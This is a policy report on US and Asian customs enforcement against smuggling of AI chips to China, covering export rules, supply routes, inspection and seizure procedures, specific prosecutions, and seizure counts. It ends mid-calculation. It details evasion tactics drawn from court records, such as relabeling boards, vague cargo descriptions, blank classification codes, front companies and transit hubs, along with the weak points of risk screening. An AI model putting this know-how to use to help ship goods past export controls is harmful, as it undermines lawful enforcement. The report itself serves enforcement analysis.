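# Customs Seizures of AI Chips: How They Work, How Much They Stop, and Where Enforcement Effort Should Go

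## Which AI chips are restricted and how they reach China

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to have a license to export advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licenses and writes and enforces the rules. Chips still reach China without licenses through false paperwork, third countries, and front companies that pose as the real buyer and pass the goods on. Customs officers can stop some of these shipments by detaining them for checks or by seizing them, which means taking them into government custody on suspicion of a violation. The rules that determine what officers may seize have changed almost every year, and the route a shipment takes affects whether they can seize it.

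### Chips, servers and a common unit

An AI chip is a high-performance processor for training or running AI models. Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market, designs its chips and has other companies manufacture them. Its Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell generation includes the B200. AMD, a US rival, sells the comparable MI300 series. Data centers usually buy these chips already installed in servers, metal cases that typically hold eight AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans.

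A server with eight H200s sold for around $250,000 in China in 2025, according to ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*, a news item that relies on traders' accounts. Nvidia's own server of that type weighs about 130 kilograms, so it is worth roughly $1,900 a kilogram. At that price, $100 million buys 400 servers, which hold 3,200 chips and weigh some 52 tonnes before packing, about half of what a large freighter aircraft can lift. Loose cards are even smaller, and a 26-year-old student carried six of them from Singapore to China in personal luggage in the autumn of 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

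It is hard to say how much extra smugglers can charge for these chips in China. ARPU described the Chinese price as only a modest premium over the world price, while an industry executive quoted in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* put the markup on banned chips at 30 to 50 percent, which would be $75,000 to $125,000 on a $250,000 server. Both estimates date from 2025, and the premium surely varies with the model and the month.

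Because models differ so much in power, a bare count of chips can mislead. Analysts therefore convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the computing power of one H100:

H100e = number of chips × (computing power of the model ÷ computing power of an H100)

A server with eight B200s counts as about 18 H100e, and one with eight of the weaker H20s as about 1.2. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The conversion is based on arithmetic speed and ignores memory, so an H200 scores the same as an H100 although it has more and faster memory, and the H20's score understates how well it runs trained models.

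### The controls since 2022

The October 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. It restricted only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon made two versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

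BIS closed that opening in October 2023. The new rule, which took effect on November 17, kept the license requirement for all of China but changed the technical test, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The test dropped link speed and instead used total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold was 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their area.

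Nvidia designed around this test too. Its H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, just under the lowest threshold that would have applied to it, but reads its memory faster than an H100 does. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 as well. Three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025), the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. The license requirement stayed and BIS began to grant licenses, so it is a little loose to call this lifting a ban, as people often do. The Congressional Research Service dates the approval of sales to August 2025, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

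A larger concession followed. On December 8, 2025 President Trump announced that H200s could go to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into force on January 15, 2026. Until then BIS had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, which in practice meant refusal. It now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

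- US customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
- the Chinese recipient screens its own users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment before it leaves.

The last condition brings the chips onto US soil, where they would presumably incur a 25 percent import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), a legal commentary.

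Licensed exports under this policy started slowly and soon stopped. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also approves imports case by case, and the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but most of that allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them and included none in its sales forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*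 (2026).

Because the export rules have changed over time, people counting smuggled chips cannot identify them by model name alone. An H800 in a Chinese data center may have arrived lawfully in the summer of 2023 or unlawfully a year later, and an H200 may have come with a license in September 2026 or without one in 2025.

### What counts as contraband in December 2026

All the chips in the table below need a license to be shipped to China, which in US export law includes Hong Kong. Macau falls under the same restrictions. The chance of getting a license varies by chip. The performance figures are rounded from the manufacturers' specifications.

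| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | H100e | Export from the United States to a buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | 0.15 | License needed since April 2025; BIS approved sales in August 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 1 | License needed; case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 1 | License needed; case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | 1.3 | License needed; case-by-case review |
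| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 2.3 | License needed; presumption of denial |

The requirement also applies to servers that contain controlled chips. Exporters classify the chips under the code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. A few related codes cover products with encryption functions.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A reseller in Malaysia that wants to send the same H200 on to Shenzhen still faces a presumption of denial. The presumption also applies to exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, because the rules depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

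That second point caused a dispute in 2026. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Exporters could then doubt which parts of the older rules survived. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that Nvidia's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI350X need a license for any buyer with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described an 18-month gap in which Chinese firms may have bought such chips without licenses, while Trump officials disputed whether there had been a gap. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) is closer to the official view, reporting that BIS reminded exporters that the earlier requirements had stayed in place throughout.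 If that is right, unlicensed sales to those subsidiaries were violations even if the chips never entered China.

The newest change to the rules matters most at the border. Since November 19, 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), advanced chips also need a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Diversion means moving goods away from the declared buyer, use or destination to one that the rules forbid. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Before the rule, an officer who doubted a shipment to a Malaysian company had to find evidence that the goods were really for China or for a Chinese-owned firm, but now the lack of a license can be enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim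 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way, so some unlicensed cargo could still arrive lawfully in the first half of December.

The summary of the November rule lists no change to the January policy on H200s. The rule does extend the controls to large-scale remote use of chips in foreign data centers. US export controls had not previously barred such use, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Renting computing power is not smuggling as this report uses the term, because no chip enters China.

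### From Taiwan to a data center

Most of these chips begin in Taiwan, where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors. Nvidia sells the finished chips, often mounted on a board, to server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn, which assemble servers in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and Southeast Asia. Some servers go straight to a large data center operator, while others first pass through a distributor and one or more resellers. The Economist described Nvidia as several steps away from the end user. Nvidia expected to sell more than six million AI chips in 2025.

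Diversion can start with the order, when a front company in a permitted country falsely tells the server maker that it is the end user. The same claim then appears in all the later paperwork. Sometimes the buyer's line of business should raise suspicion. The Economist gives the example of Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical firm in Mumbai that exported $322 million of technology goods to Russia in 2024, many of them Dell servers with Nvidia chips. The United States sanctioned the firm for re-exporting restricted chips, which is an administrative step and not a conviction. Those goods went to Russia, but an inspector would see the same mismatch between business and cargo if a front company were buying for China.

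A distributor further along the supply chain may sell genuine chips to a reseller who sends them on. By then the original export is complete, and its paperwork may be correct. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three likely pathways to Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutions acquire the chips directly. ARPU had earlier found procurement contracts under which two universities, in Shenzhen and Wuhan, received six servers with restricted Hopper chips.

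Chips may be diverted to China even after delivery to a real data center. In December 2025 the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Blackwell chips for DeepSeek had first been installed in data centers in countries where their sale was legal. Companies that develop server equipment inspected the installations, and then someone dismantled the servers and shipped the chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The report remains unproven. If it is accurate, the shipment to the data center would have passed any customs inspection, because the declared destination was true at the time.

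In many of these cases the goods never enter US territory. A server assembled in Taiwan for a buyer in Malaysia flies from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur, and if the buyer diverts it, it flies on to China. US law still applies, because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. But unless the cargo passes through a US port or airport, American officials can only ask another government to stop it, or pursue the people involved afterwards. Under the January 2026 policy, licensed H200s must pass through the United States for testing, but smugglers can avoid US territory.

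Receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal inside China, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, and distributors sell them openly. The newspaper found several Chinese distributors that began supplying B200s in May 2025, shortly after Washington stopped sales of the H20. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that more than 70 distributors advertised restricted chips, many promising delivery within weeks. Researchers can read these advertisements and contracts. But because the trade is legal in China, US investigators cannot expect Chinese police to arrest the final buyers, and BIS has had difficulty inspecting even licensed buyers.

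### The agencies

BIS writes the rules, decides on licenses, checks foreign buyers and can impose civil penalties. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects, detains and seizes cargo at US ports and airports. Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, conducts criminal investigations into smuggling. The Justice Department prosecutes the cases and asks courts for forfeiture, which transfers ownership of seized goods or money to the government.

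According to Fortune (2026), BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China in the year to May 2026. Of that, $252 million came from one company, Applied Materials, and concerned chipmaking machines, so AI chips account for at most about $168 million.

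## How customs officers select, hold and seize a shipment

A customs officer at a US airport usually decides whether to stop a shipment before seeing it, starting with a form that the exporter sends to the government, often only hours before the flight. If something looks wrong, the officer can hold the cargo, open it and ask BIS whether it needed a license. Officers then release the goods or seize them, and seized goods may be forfeited. Chips that fly from Taiwan to Malaysia never go through this procedure, so Malaysian officers have to stop them under Malaysian law.

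### The export filing

Exporters or their shipping agents submit the form, called Electronic Export Information, through CBP's Automated Export System. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities*, as of October 2025 they must file for goods worth more than $2,500 under a single commodity code, for anything that needs a license, and for nearly all controlled goods going to China, whatever the value. The filing names the parties, describes the goods and gives their commodity code, quantity and value. It also gives the legal basis for the export, which can be a license number, an exception in the rules or a declaration that the goods need no license.

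For most controlled goods, the filer must add the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which for AI chips and servers is usually 3A090 or 4A090. If the chips or servers fall under one of the related codes, the description must begin with ".z". Officers can search for these entries, so an honest exporter's AI chips are easy to find. But exporters classify their own goods and do not need BIS to confirm the classification first. Knowingly filing false information is a crime, though a shipping agent who reasonably relied on a client's information has a defense.

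A false filing can look ordinary. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) describes exports that a New York shipping company listed as "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board" in filings between March 12 and May 13, 2025. The company declared they needed no license, gave an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination, and left the ECCN blank. Fox, a BIS special agent, believes at least some of the adapters were Nvidia boards. His affidavit supports a criminal charge against the head of a Virginia IT company, and its contents are allegations.

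The blank code field would not have made the shipments look suspicious. Exporters may leave it empty for goods that are uncontrolled or under only the mildest controls, unless the goods are going to China, Russia or Venezuela, so a blank is normal for a real adapter bound for Canada. Every filing for boards with H200s must include the code.

Officers also have little time. The Census Bureau's trade regulations generally require the filing two hours before departure for air cargo, which is how servers usually travel, and 24 hours before loading for sea cargo. Some approved exporters may file up to five days after departure, although BIS can refuse to allow this if their goods need a license.

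### How CBP chooses what to hold

CBP uses automated targeting systems to assess the risk of each outbound shipment, according to *Export Controls* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that for incoming cargo, the software flags some shipments and places a hold on them, and officers then research each flagged shipment and choose which to examine. Exports probably go through a similar process, but CBP does not publish its scoring rules.

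The volume of exports makes selection hard. CBP officials told GAO that almost 3 million shipments left the United States each month. Exports to China and Hong Kong totaled 1,786,369 in fiscal year 2024, or about 4,900 a day, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Officers must also consider exports to other places, because smugglers usually declare a destination other than China or Hong Kong.

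Suppose that 30 of the 3 million monthly shipments contain smuggled chips, and that a scoring rule flags all 30 but also flags one in every thousand innocent shipments. Officers would have to hold about 3,030 shipments, and only 1 percent of them would contain smuggled chips. Real scoring rules will also miss some smuggled chips.

Commodity codes hardly narrow the search. Customs services around the world use the Harmonized System, which classifies goods by type, regardless of computing speed. A server with eight H200s falls under heading 8471, automatic data processing machines, along with laptops and office email servers. A bare board can fall under 8473, which covers computer parts, and a loose processor under 8542 with other integrated circuits. The longer US codes do not specify processing power either. A smuggler can therefore give the correct commodity code without revealing that the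 goods need a license. The ECCN separates AI hardware from ordinary computers, but a smuggler will omit it or give a false one.

Officers can do better by comparing several entries. At around $1,900 a kilogram, an AI server is worth far more for its weight than most electrical goods, so a high value for the weight beside an ordinary description is a reason to look closer. That sign disappears if the exporter understates the value. Mohawk Global's *15 Reasons Customs May Detain/Seize Your Exports*, a freight company's notes on a CBP webinar, lists values falsely declared as under $2,500 among the common reasons for holding exports, along with late and missing filings. Software can easily find a late filing but will have more trouble detecting false information in one that is complete and on time.

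The names of the parties may be more useful, if someone has already checked them. Fox reports that the exporter named on the Canadian shipments had an address in Colorado. Agents who went there found a co-working space where nobody knew of the company, and they could find no valid bank account or business activity. The contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen. An officer with two hours before a flight could not have discovered all this. Agents looked up the shipping company's filings in May 2025, two months after the adapters first appeared in them. They found the goods through information about a warehouse. So a risk score depends heavily on what investigators have already learned and passed on.

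### Opening the boxes

Officers can search outbound cargo at the border without a warrant. CBP does most of this work, but agents from BIS's Office of Export Enforcement may also inspect and detain goods further inland, such as in a warehouse or at a freight forwarder's premises. They can stop a carrier from loading cargo, take samples, and demand invoices and other records. *Authority of the Office of Export Enforcement* (2014), an older version of the regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, explicitly assigned enforcement to customs officers and postmasters. Since 2020, the regulation has instead referred to BIS's enforcement officials and anyone they designate. CBP has separate powers under customs law.

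Officers' basic task is to compare the goods with the filing. A board with eight large processors under heavy metal coolers does not look much like an adapter, but its labels may say it is one. Fox writes that in the New Jersey warehouse where agents found the goods, an undercover agent watched two men stick labels with the brand name SANDKYAN over Nvidia's product codes. One of the men explained that this was for "export purposes". Searches turned up no company of that name.

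The packaging had also changed. New tape covered the anti-tampering tape, and new labels described the contents as "Adapter Group", made in Taiwan, with new serial numbers. Manufacturers can often use a serial number to trace the first buyer, so a false one removes a useful lead. Agents found no papers in the warehouse showing where the goods had come from, apart from two bills of lading and an invoice for 100 H200s that listed Australia as the destination. An inspector could notice most of this without understanding AI chips, but only by opening the box or at least walking around the pallet.

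If the aircraft has already left, BIS can order the carrier to unload the shipment for inspection or bring it back to the United States. It can also have the carrier unload the goods at a stop on the way and keep them in custody there. The regulation also covers carriers in foreign countries, though a foreign airline with no US business might be hard to compel.

### Whether the goods needed a license

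An officer who finds a server full of H200s must still determine whether its export was illegal, which depends on the model, the destination and the buyer. CBP can compare a license with the cargo, but when the exporter has claimed that no license is needed, officers ask BIS for a ruling, called a license determination.

GAO found in 2012 that these rulings were often late, which could hinder investigations and prosecutions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) reported that enforcement agencies struggled to get timely and complete information on whether a violation had occurred, and that cooperation often depended on personal relationships between investigators. Both findings are old and cover all controlled goods. AI chips should be easier to rule on than many of those goods, because the main test uses figures that the manufacturer publishes for each model.

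Relabeling can remove that advantage. Agents could not identify the model of 23 Nvidia boards among the goods in New Jersey because someone had altered the labels. They also left the classification of 14 boxes of H200 units undecided because they did not know the specifications. The rest included 91 boards with eight H200s each. BIS valued the boards and servers at about $30.3 million.

The true destination can be harder to establish than the chip model, because nothing in the box shows it. The November 2026 rule has made this less important for Malaysia and the four other countries it covers, which do not include Canada or Japan.

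### Release, seizure and forfeiture

The owner keeps their rights during detention, and officers release the goods if the exporter's answers satisfy them. Exporters have good reason to respond quickly. Mondaq's *What to Know About CBP Export Seizures* explains that CBP will sometimes settle the matter directly with the exporter before it seizes the shipment, but after a seizure the owner has to file a petition for relief.

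The exchange also gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. BIS removed the New Jersey goods in May 2025 and sent a detention notice on June 3 to a lawyer who said he represented the owner. According to Fox, the people behind the shipment then worked out a false account of the supply chain to present to BIS. They had earlier paid $1 million to get the goods back, believing that the undercover agent had stolen them.

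To seize goods, officers need probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a violation has taken place or is about to. This is a much lower standard than the proof required in a criminal court. CBP uses two statutes, both quoted in Learn Export Compliance's *Adding Injury to Insult*. Under 22 U.S.C. 401, which officers use mainly for arms, they "may seize and detain" goods that someone intends to export unlawfully. For goods under BIS's rules, including AI chips, they use 19 U.S.C. 1595a(d), under which merchandise that someone exports or tries to export unlawfully "shall be seized and forfeited". BIS agents can also seize goods and begin forfeiture themselves.

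Seized chips may still return to their owner. CBP can give up its claim to them in return for a payment, and according to the law firm Torres Trade Law, CBP has a schedule of recommended amounts. A company with an export compliance program can expect better terms than one without. If CBP returned AI chips this way, they would still need a license to go to China, but they would be back on the market. A tally of seizures would then overstate smugglers' losses.

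Without such a settlement, the government moves to forfeiture. Customs law generally lets an agency complete the forfeiture of goods worth up to $500,000 by giving notice, provided nobody contests it. Above that value, the government has to go to court. At $250,000 a server, a shipment of three exceeds the limit, so most seizures of AI servers will eventually involve the Justice Department.

### The ALX Solutions case

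In December 2024, US customs officers checked a shipment of H100s and RTX 4090 graphics cards from ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California with three known employees, according to court documents cited in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. Both products need a license for export to China, and the company had none. The exporter had also labeled the shipment falsely, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Federal authorities arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025 and charged them with violating export control law. The charges carry a maximum of 20 years in prison, and both defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

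The company's records contained several warning signs. It was founded in 2022, shortly after the chip controls began. At least 20 earlier shipments had gone to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, which is unusual for goods that only a data center can use. Those companies never paid for the goods; firms in Hong Kong and mainland China did, including one Chinese company that paid $1 million in January 2024. Freifeld reported for Reuters that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared end users in Singapore and Japan. Customs officers could have seen the forwarders' names on the export filings, but they would not have seen the payments or what ALX had told Supermicro.

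The Justice Department does not explain in its announcement what first led investigators to ALX, so the case is not clearly a success for border inspection. The customs check is one possibility. Another is a 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million, which named a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not confirm that the goods had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the listed address. If the officer's inquiry came before December 2024, it may be why customs looked at the shipment. Either way, the check came after at least 20 shipments had left the country and about seven months before the arrests. Before the arrests, agents searched the company's office and found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

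### Audits of outbound inspection

Customs agencies mostly check what enters a country, and US auditors have found that checks on exports suffer as a result. In *Audit of CBP Export Control Activities* (2007), the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General concluded that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers at the ports did not consistently select and inspect outbound cargo. It also found that CBP had shifted resources within its export control work since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and did not devote enough to that work. CBP lacked the information to monitor the program and had no measures of its results. It accepted most of the recommendations.

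Two years later CBP created an Outbound Enforcement Division. GAO found in 2012 that the agency had assigned 658 of its 20,455 officers, about 3 percent, to outbound work, which covered departing passengers as well as cargo. In Baltimore, managers often sent these officers to inspect arrivals at the airport when it was busy. CBP did not record how many hours its outbound officers spent on export controls nationwide, but the total was probably less than 658 full-time officers would have worked.

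Both audits came out at least ten years before the first AI chip controls, and CBP may have improved since, so they cannot show how well it inspects servers today. Still, a port director in 2026 has the same reason to move officers when several full flights land at once.

In 2023, the Homeland Security inspector general found that officers at many land crossings to Mexico and Canada carried out no outbound inspections. HSToday reports that officers seized $58 million in currency and 2,306 firearms from people leaving the country in fiscal years 2018 through 2022. The audit covered personal vehicles and pedestrians, so it is relevant to someone who carries a few loose chips across the border. Pallets of servers leave as commercial cargo, which officers select for inspection using the filing and the risk score.

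### Malaysia's permit rule and two airport seizures

The transit country's law matters most for chips already in Asia. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit under its Strategic Trade Act for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The rule followed pressure from Washington, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). "US origin" must have a broad meaning here, since a rule confined to chips made in the United States would miss most of Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan.

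The 2025 rule also requires a permit for goods in transit or transshipment, which closes what would otherwise be a large gap. Airports such as Kuala Lumpur's have free trade zones, where companies can unload, store and reship goods without formally importing them or paying duty. The paperwork is lighter than for imports, and the goods may leave again within a day. Malaysian officers also have less to prove than American officers often do. They do not have to show that the chips were going to China, because re-export without a permit is a violation whatever the destination.

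Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport used the rule at least twice in 2026. On June 5 they found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, which had arrived by air in the free trade zone (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). On October 15 they found 30 more in the same zone (AsiaOne, *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*, 2026). Both shipments were bound for another Asian country, which customs did not name.

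| | June 5, 2026 | October 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Total value, in ringgit | 52.9 million | about 49.5 million |
| Value per server, in ringgit | about 735,000 | about 1,650,000 |
| Value per server, in US dollars at the October rate | about $180,000 | about $400,000 |
| False description | "computer components" | "electronic components" |

The October servers were each worth more than twice as much as the June servers. They may have contained newer chips, but a different configuration or valuation method could also explain some of the gap. Customs published neither the models nor the number of chips. If every server held eight chips, the June shipment contained 576 and the October shipment 240. Nobody can convert these figures into H100e without knowing the model.

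The descriptions were vague, but a server is made of computer components, so an officer who saw only that phrase and a commodity code would have had little reason to object. The airport's customs directors said officers found the servers during inspections but did not explain why they chose these shipments. A tip seems at least as likely as a random check, especially in October, when customs was already investigating the people it suspected.

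Officials believe that one syndicate was behind both shipments. They link it to at least five cases, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The June and October shipments alone come to 102.4 million ringgit, so either the other cases were small, officers seized little in them, or the total is very rough. Fortune describes the five cases as attempted smuggling operations, and nobody outside the syndicate knows how many other attempts succeeded.

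To assist each investigation, customs called in a Malaysian company that had facilitated the shipment. Neither announcement mentioned criminal charges. According to customs, the syndicate routed the servers through Malaysia so that they would face no restrictions on the next leg. The declared transit stop thus helped hide the final destination from authorities in the place the goods were shipped from, and the vague description was meant for the officers in Kuala Lumpur.

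### Singapore and Hong Kong

In 2012, GAO named both cities, along with the United Arab Emirates, as potential hubs for illegal transshipment because so much trade passes through them. Their customs officers have wide powers to inspect and detain cargo but no general duty to enforce American rules.

Singapore requires permits to export or transship goods on its strategic goods list, and sometimes for goods that merely pass through. The list follows international control agreements. Some AI servers may be powerful enough to fall under it, but BIS's chip thresholds are American measures, and Singapore's government has said it has no obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. Singapore does prosecute deception, and in early 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. A Singaporean officer who finds Nvidia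 servers under a false description can therefore act on that description, but might have no grounds to seize the same servers if their papers were accurate.

Hong Kong also requires licenses for trade in strategic goods, using a list based on international ones, and its Customs and Excise Department can seize unlicensed goods. Its government enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries, so US officials can expect little help there. Under US law, an unlicensed H200 that lands at Hong Kong's airport has already reached a forbidden destination, and the last practical chance to stop it was at the previous airport.

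### Chinese customs

In the autumn of 2025, Chinese customs officers also began stopping Nvidia chips. According to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, teams of officers went to major ports to check semiconductor shipments closely. They first targeted the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, both designed by Nvidia to comply with US limits. In September, Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop ordering Nvidia's products, and wanted them to use domestic chips.

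One person told the newspaper that the checks had since widened to all advanced semiconductors, partly to catch smuggled chips that breach US controls. Before then, customs had done little to prevent chip imports as long as the importer paid the duties. Some officials also looked into whether companies had made false declarations in the past.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people, only one of whom described the extension to smuggled chips. Chinese customs did not respond to its questions. Deccan Chronicle's *China Steps Up Customs Crackdown on Nvidia AI Chips* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

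If the account is right, smugglers faced an extra inspection at the Chinese end of the route, at least for a time. The inspection would have enforced China's import rules and industrial policy, so Beijing could ease it whenever it wanted more foreign chips. An importer who correctly declared unlicensed H200s and paid the duty might have had trouble in October 2025 but none a year earlier, although exporting the chips broke US law in both years.

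## How many AI chips have been seized

No government seems to publish a count of seized AI chips, so any estimate has to rely on press releases, court records and news reports. These describe the goods as chips, boards or servers, or give only their value. Converted to a common unit, the seizures in public cases from January 2024 to early December 2026 total roughly 2,400 to 4,700 H100e. Authorities have probably seized more, since they do not announce every seizure and court files can stay sealed for months.

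The count leaves out the Chinese customs checks that the Financial Times reported in autumn 2025, because much of what officers held up may have been lawful under US rules.

### What the official totals cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025 (October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025), according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These figures cover everything BIS controls, and the report does not count chips separately. The convictions it lists for the same year involved goods as varied as firearms sent to Mexico, aircraft parts sent to Venezuela and a jig grinder (a precision machine tool) sent to Russia.

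The totals also count enforcement actions regardless of size, so a seizure of one rifle part and a seizure of a hundred servers would presumably each add one. The two figures also don't mean that a third of detentions end in seizure, because agents may seize goods they detained the year before, or seize goods without detaining them first.

The report gives no 2024 figure for detentions or seizures, so it is unclear whether 232 seizures was a rise or a fall. It does compare calendar year 2025 with 2024 on other measures. Administrative penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution from $6 million to $216 million, and indictments from 112 to 162. Administrative penalties are a poor substitute for seizure counts, since $95 million of the 2025 total came from a single settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip design tools.

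At least two of the 705 detentions probably involved AI chips, because BIS agents detained Nvidia boards in Atlanta in February 2025 and in New Jersey that May. Both detentions were part of the same investigation.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on December 8, 2025. According to its *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

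The Wire China used court documents to trace the orders and found that Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for around $160 million. The headline figure therefore looks like the value of his order, much of which may never have reached a port. Lenovo says Hsu gave it false paperwork, and nothing in the documents indicates that the company took part in the scheme.

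The first order, which Hao Global placed in October 2024, got through. It was for 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, at a total price of $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but Hao Global was buying the boards for a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected them in North Carolina that November and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

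The second order was for 300 baseboards at $55.6 million, and the real buyer was a Hong Kong logistics company. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. He tried to export the first 32 boards through Atlanta in February 2025, and BIS agents detained them.

The group then turned to warehouses around New York, including the one in New Jersey where an undercover agent watched workers relabel Nvidia boards. Investigators found five shipments of chips to these warehouses. Two came from a supplier in Massachusetts and were unrelated to Hsu's purchases, so not all the goods that agents found there are part of his $160 million.

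After agents removed the New Jersey goods, the smugglers sent a team to inspect them on May 27, and an affiliate then wired the $1 million ransom to a government-controlled account. When the group came back with three trucks to collect the pallets, BIS detained the goods. Prosecutors later charged Fanyue Gong, who they say directed the relabeling, and Benlin Yuan, who they say organized the inspection team. Both have pleaded not guilty.

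The press release leaves the value of the seized chips unclear. Its subtitle refers to more than $50 million in "Advanced GPUs", but its text refers to over $50 million in "Nvidia technologies and cash". *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, the version from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, repeats the claim about GPUs and omits the cash. Both releases also say that Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. That money helped pay for the scheme, and nothing suggests that it is the same $50 million that the government seized.

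The known goods add up to less than $50 million. BIS valued the New Jersey boards and servers at about $30.3 million. At the average price in Hsu's second order, the 32 Atlanta boards were worth about $5.9 million. The $1 million ransom, if the government counted it, brings the total to roughly $37 million. The other $13 million or more could come from cash, hardware that no public document describes, or higher valuations.

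### Turning dollars into chips

Hsu's purchases are useful beyond his own case, because they give both prices and quantities. His second order contained 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, which confirms that each of the 300 boards held eight chips. The price per chip was therefore:

$55.6 million ÷ 2,400 chips = about $23,200

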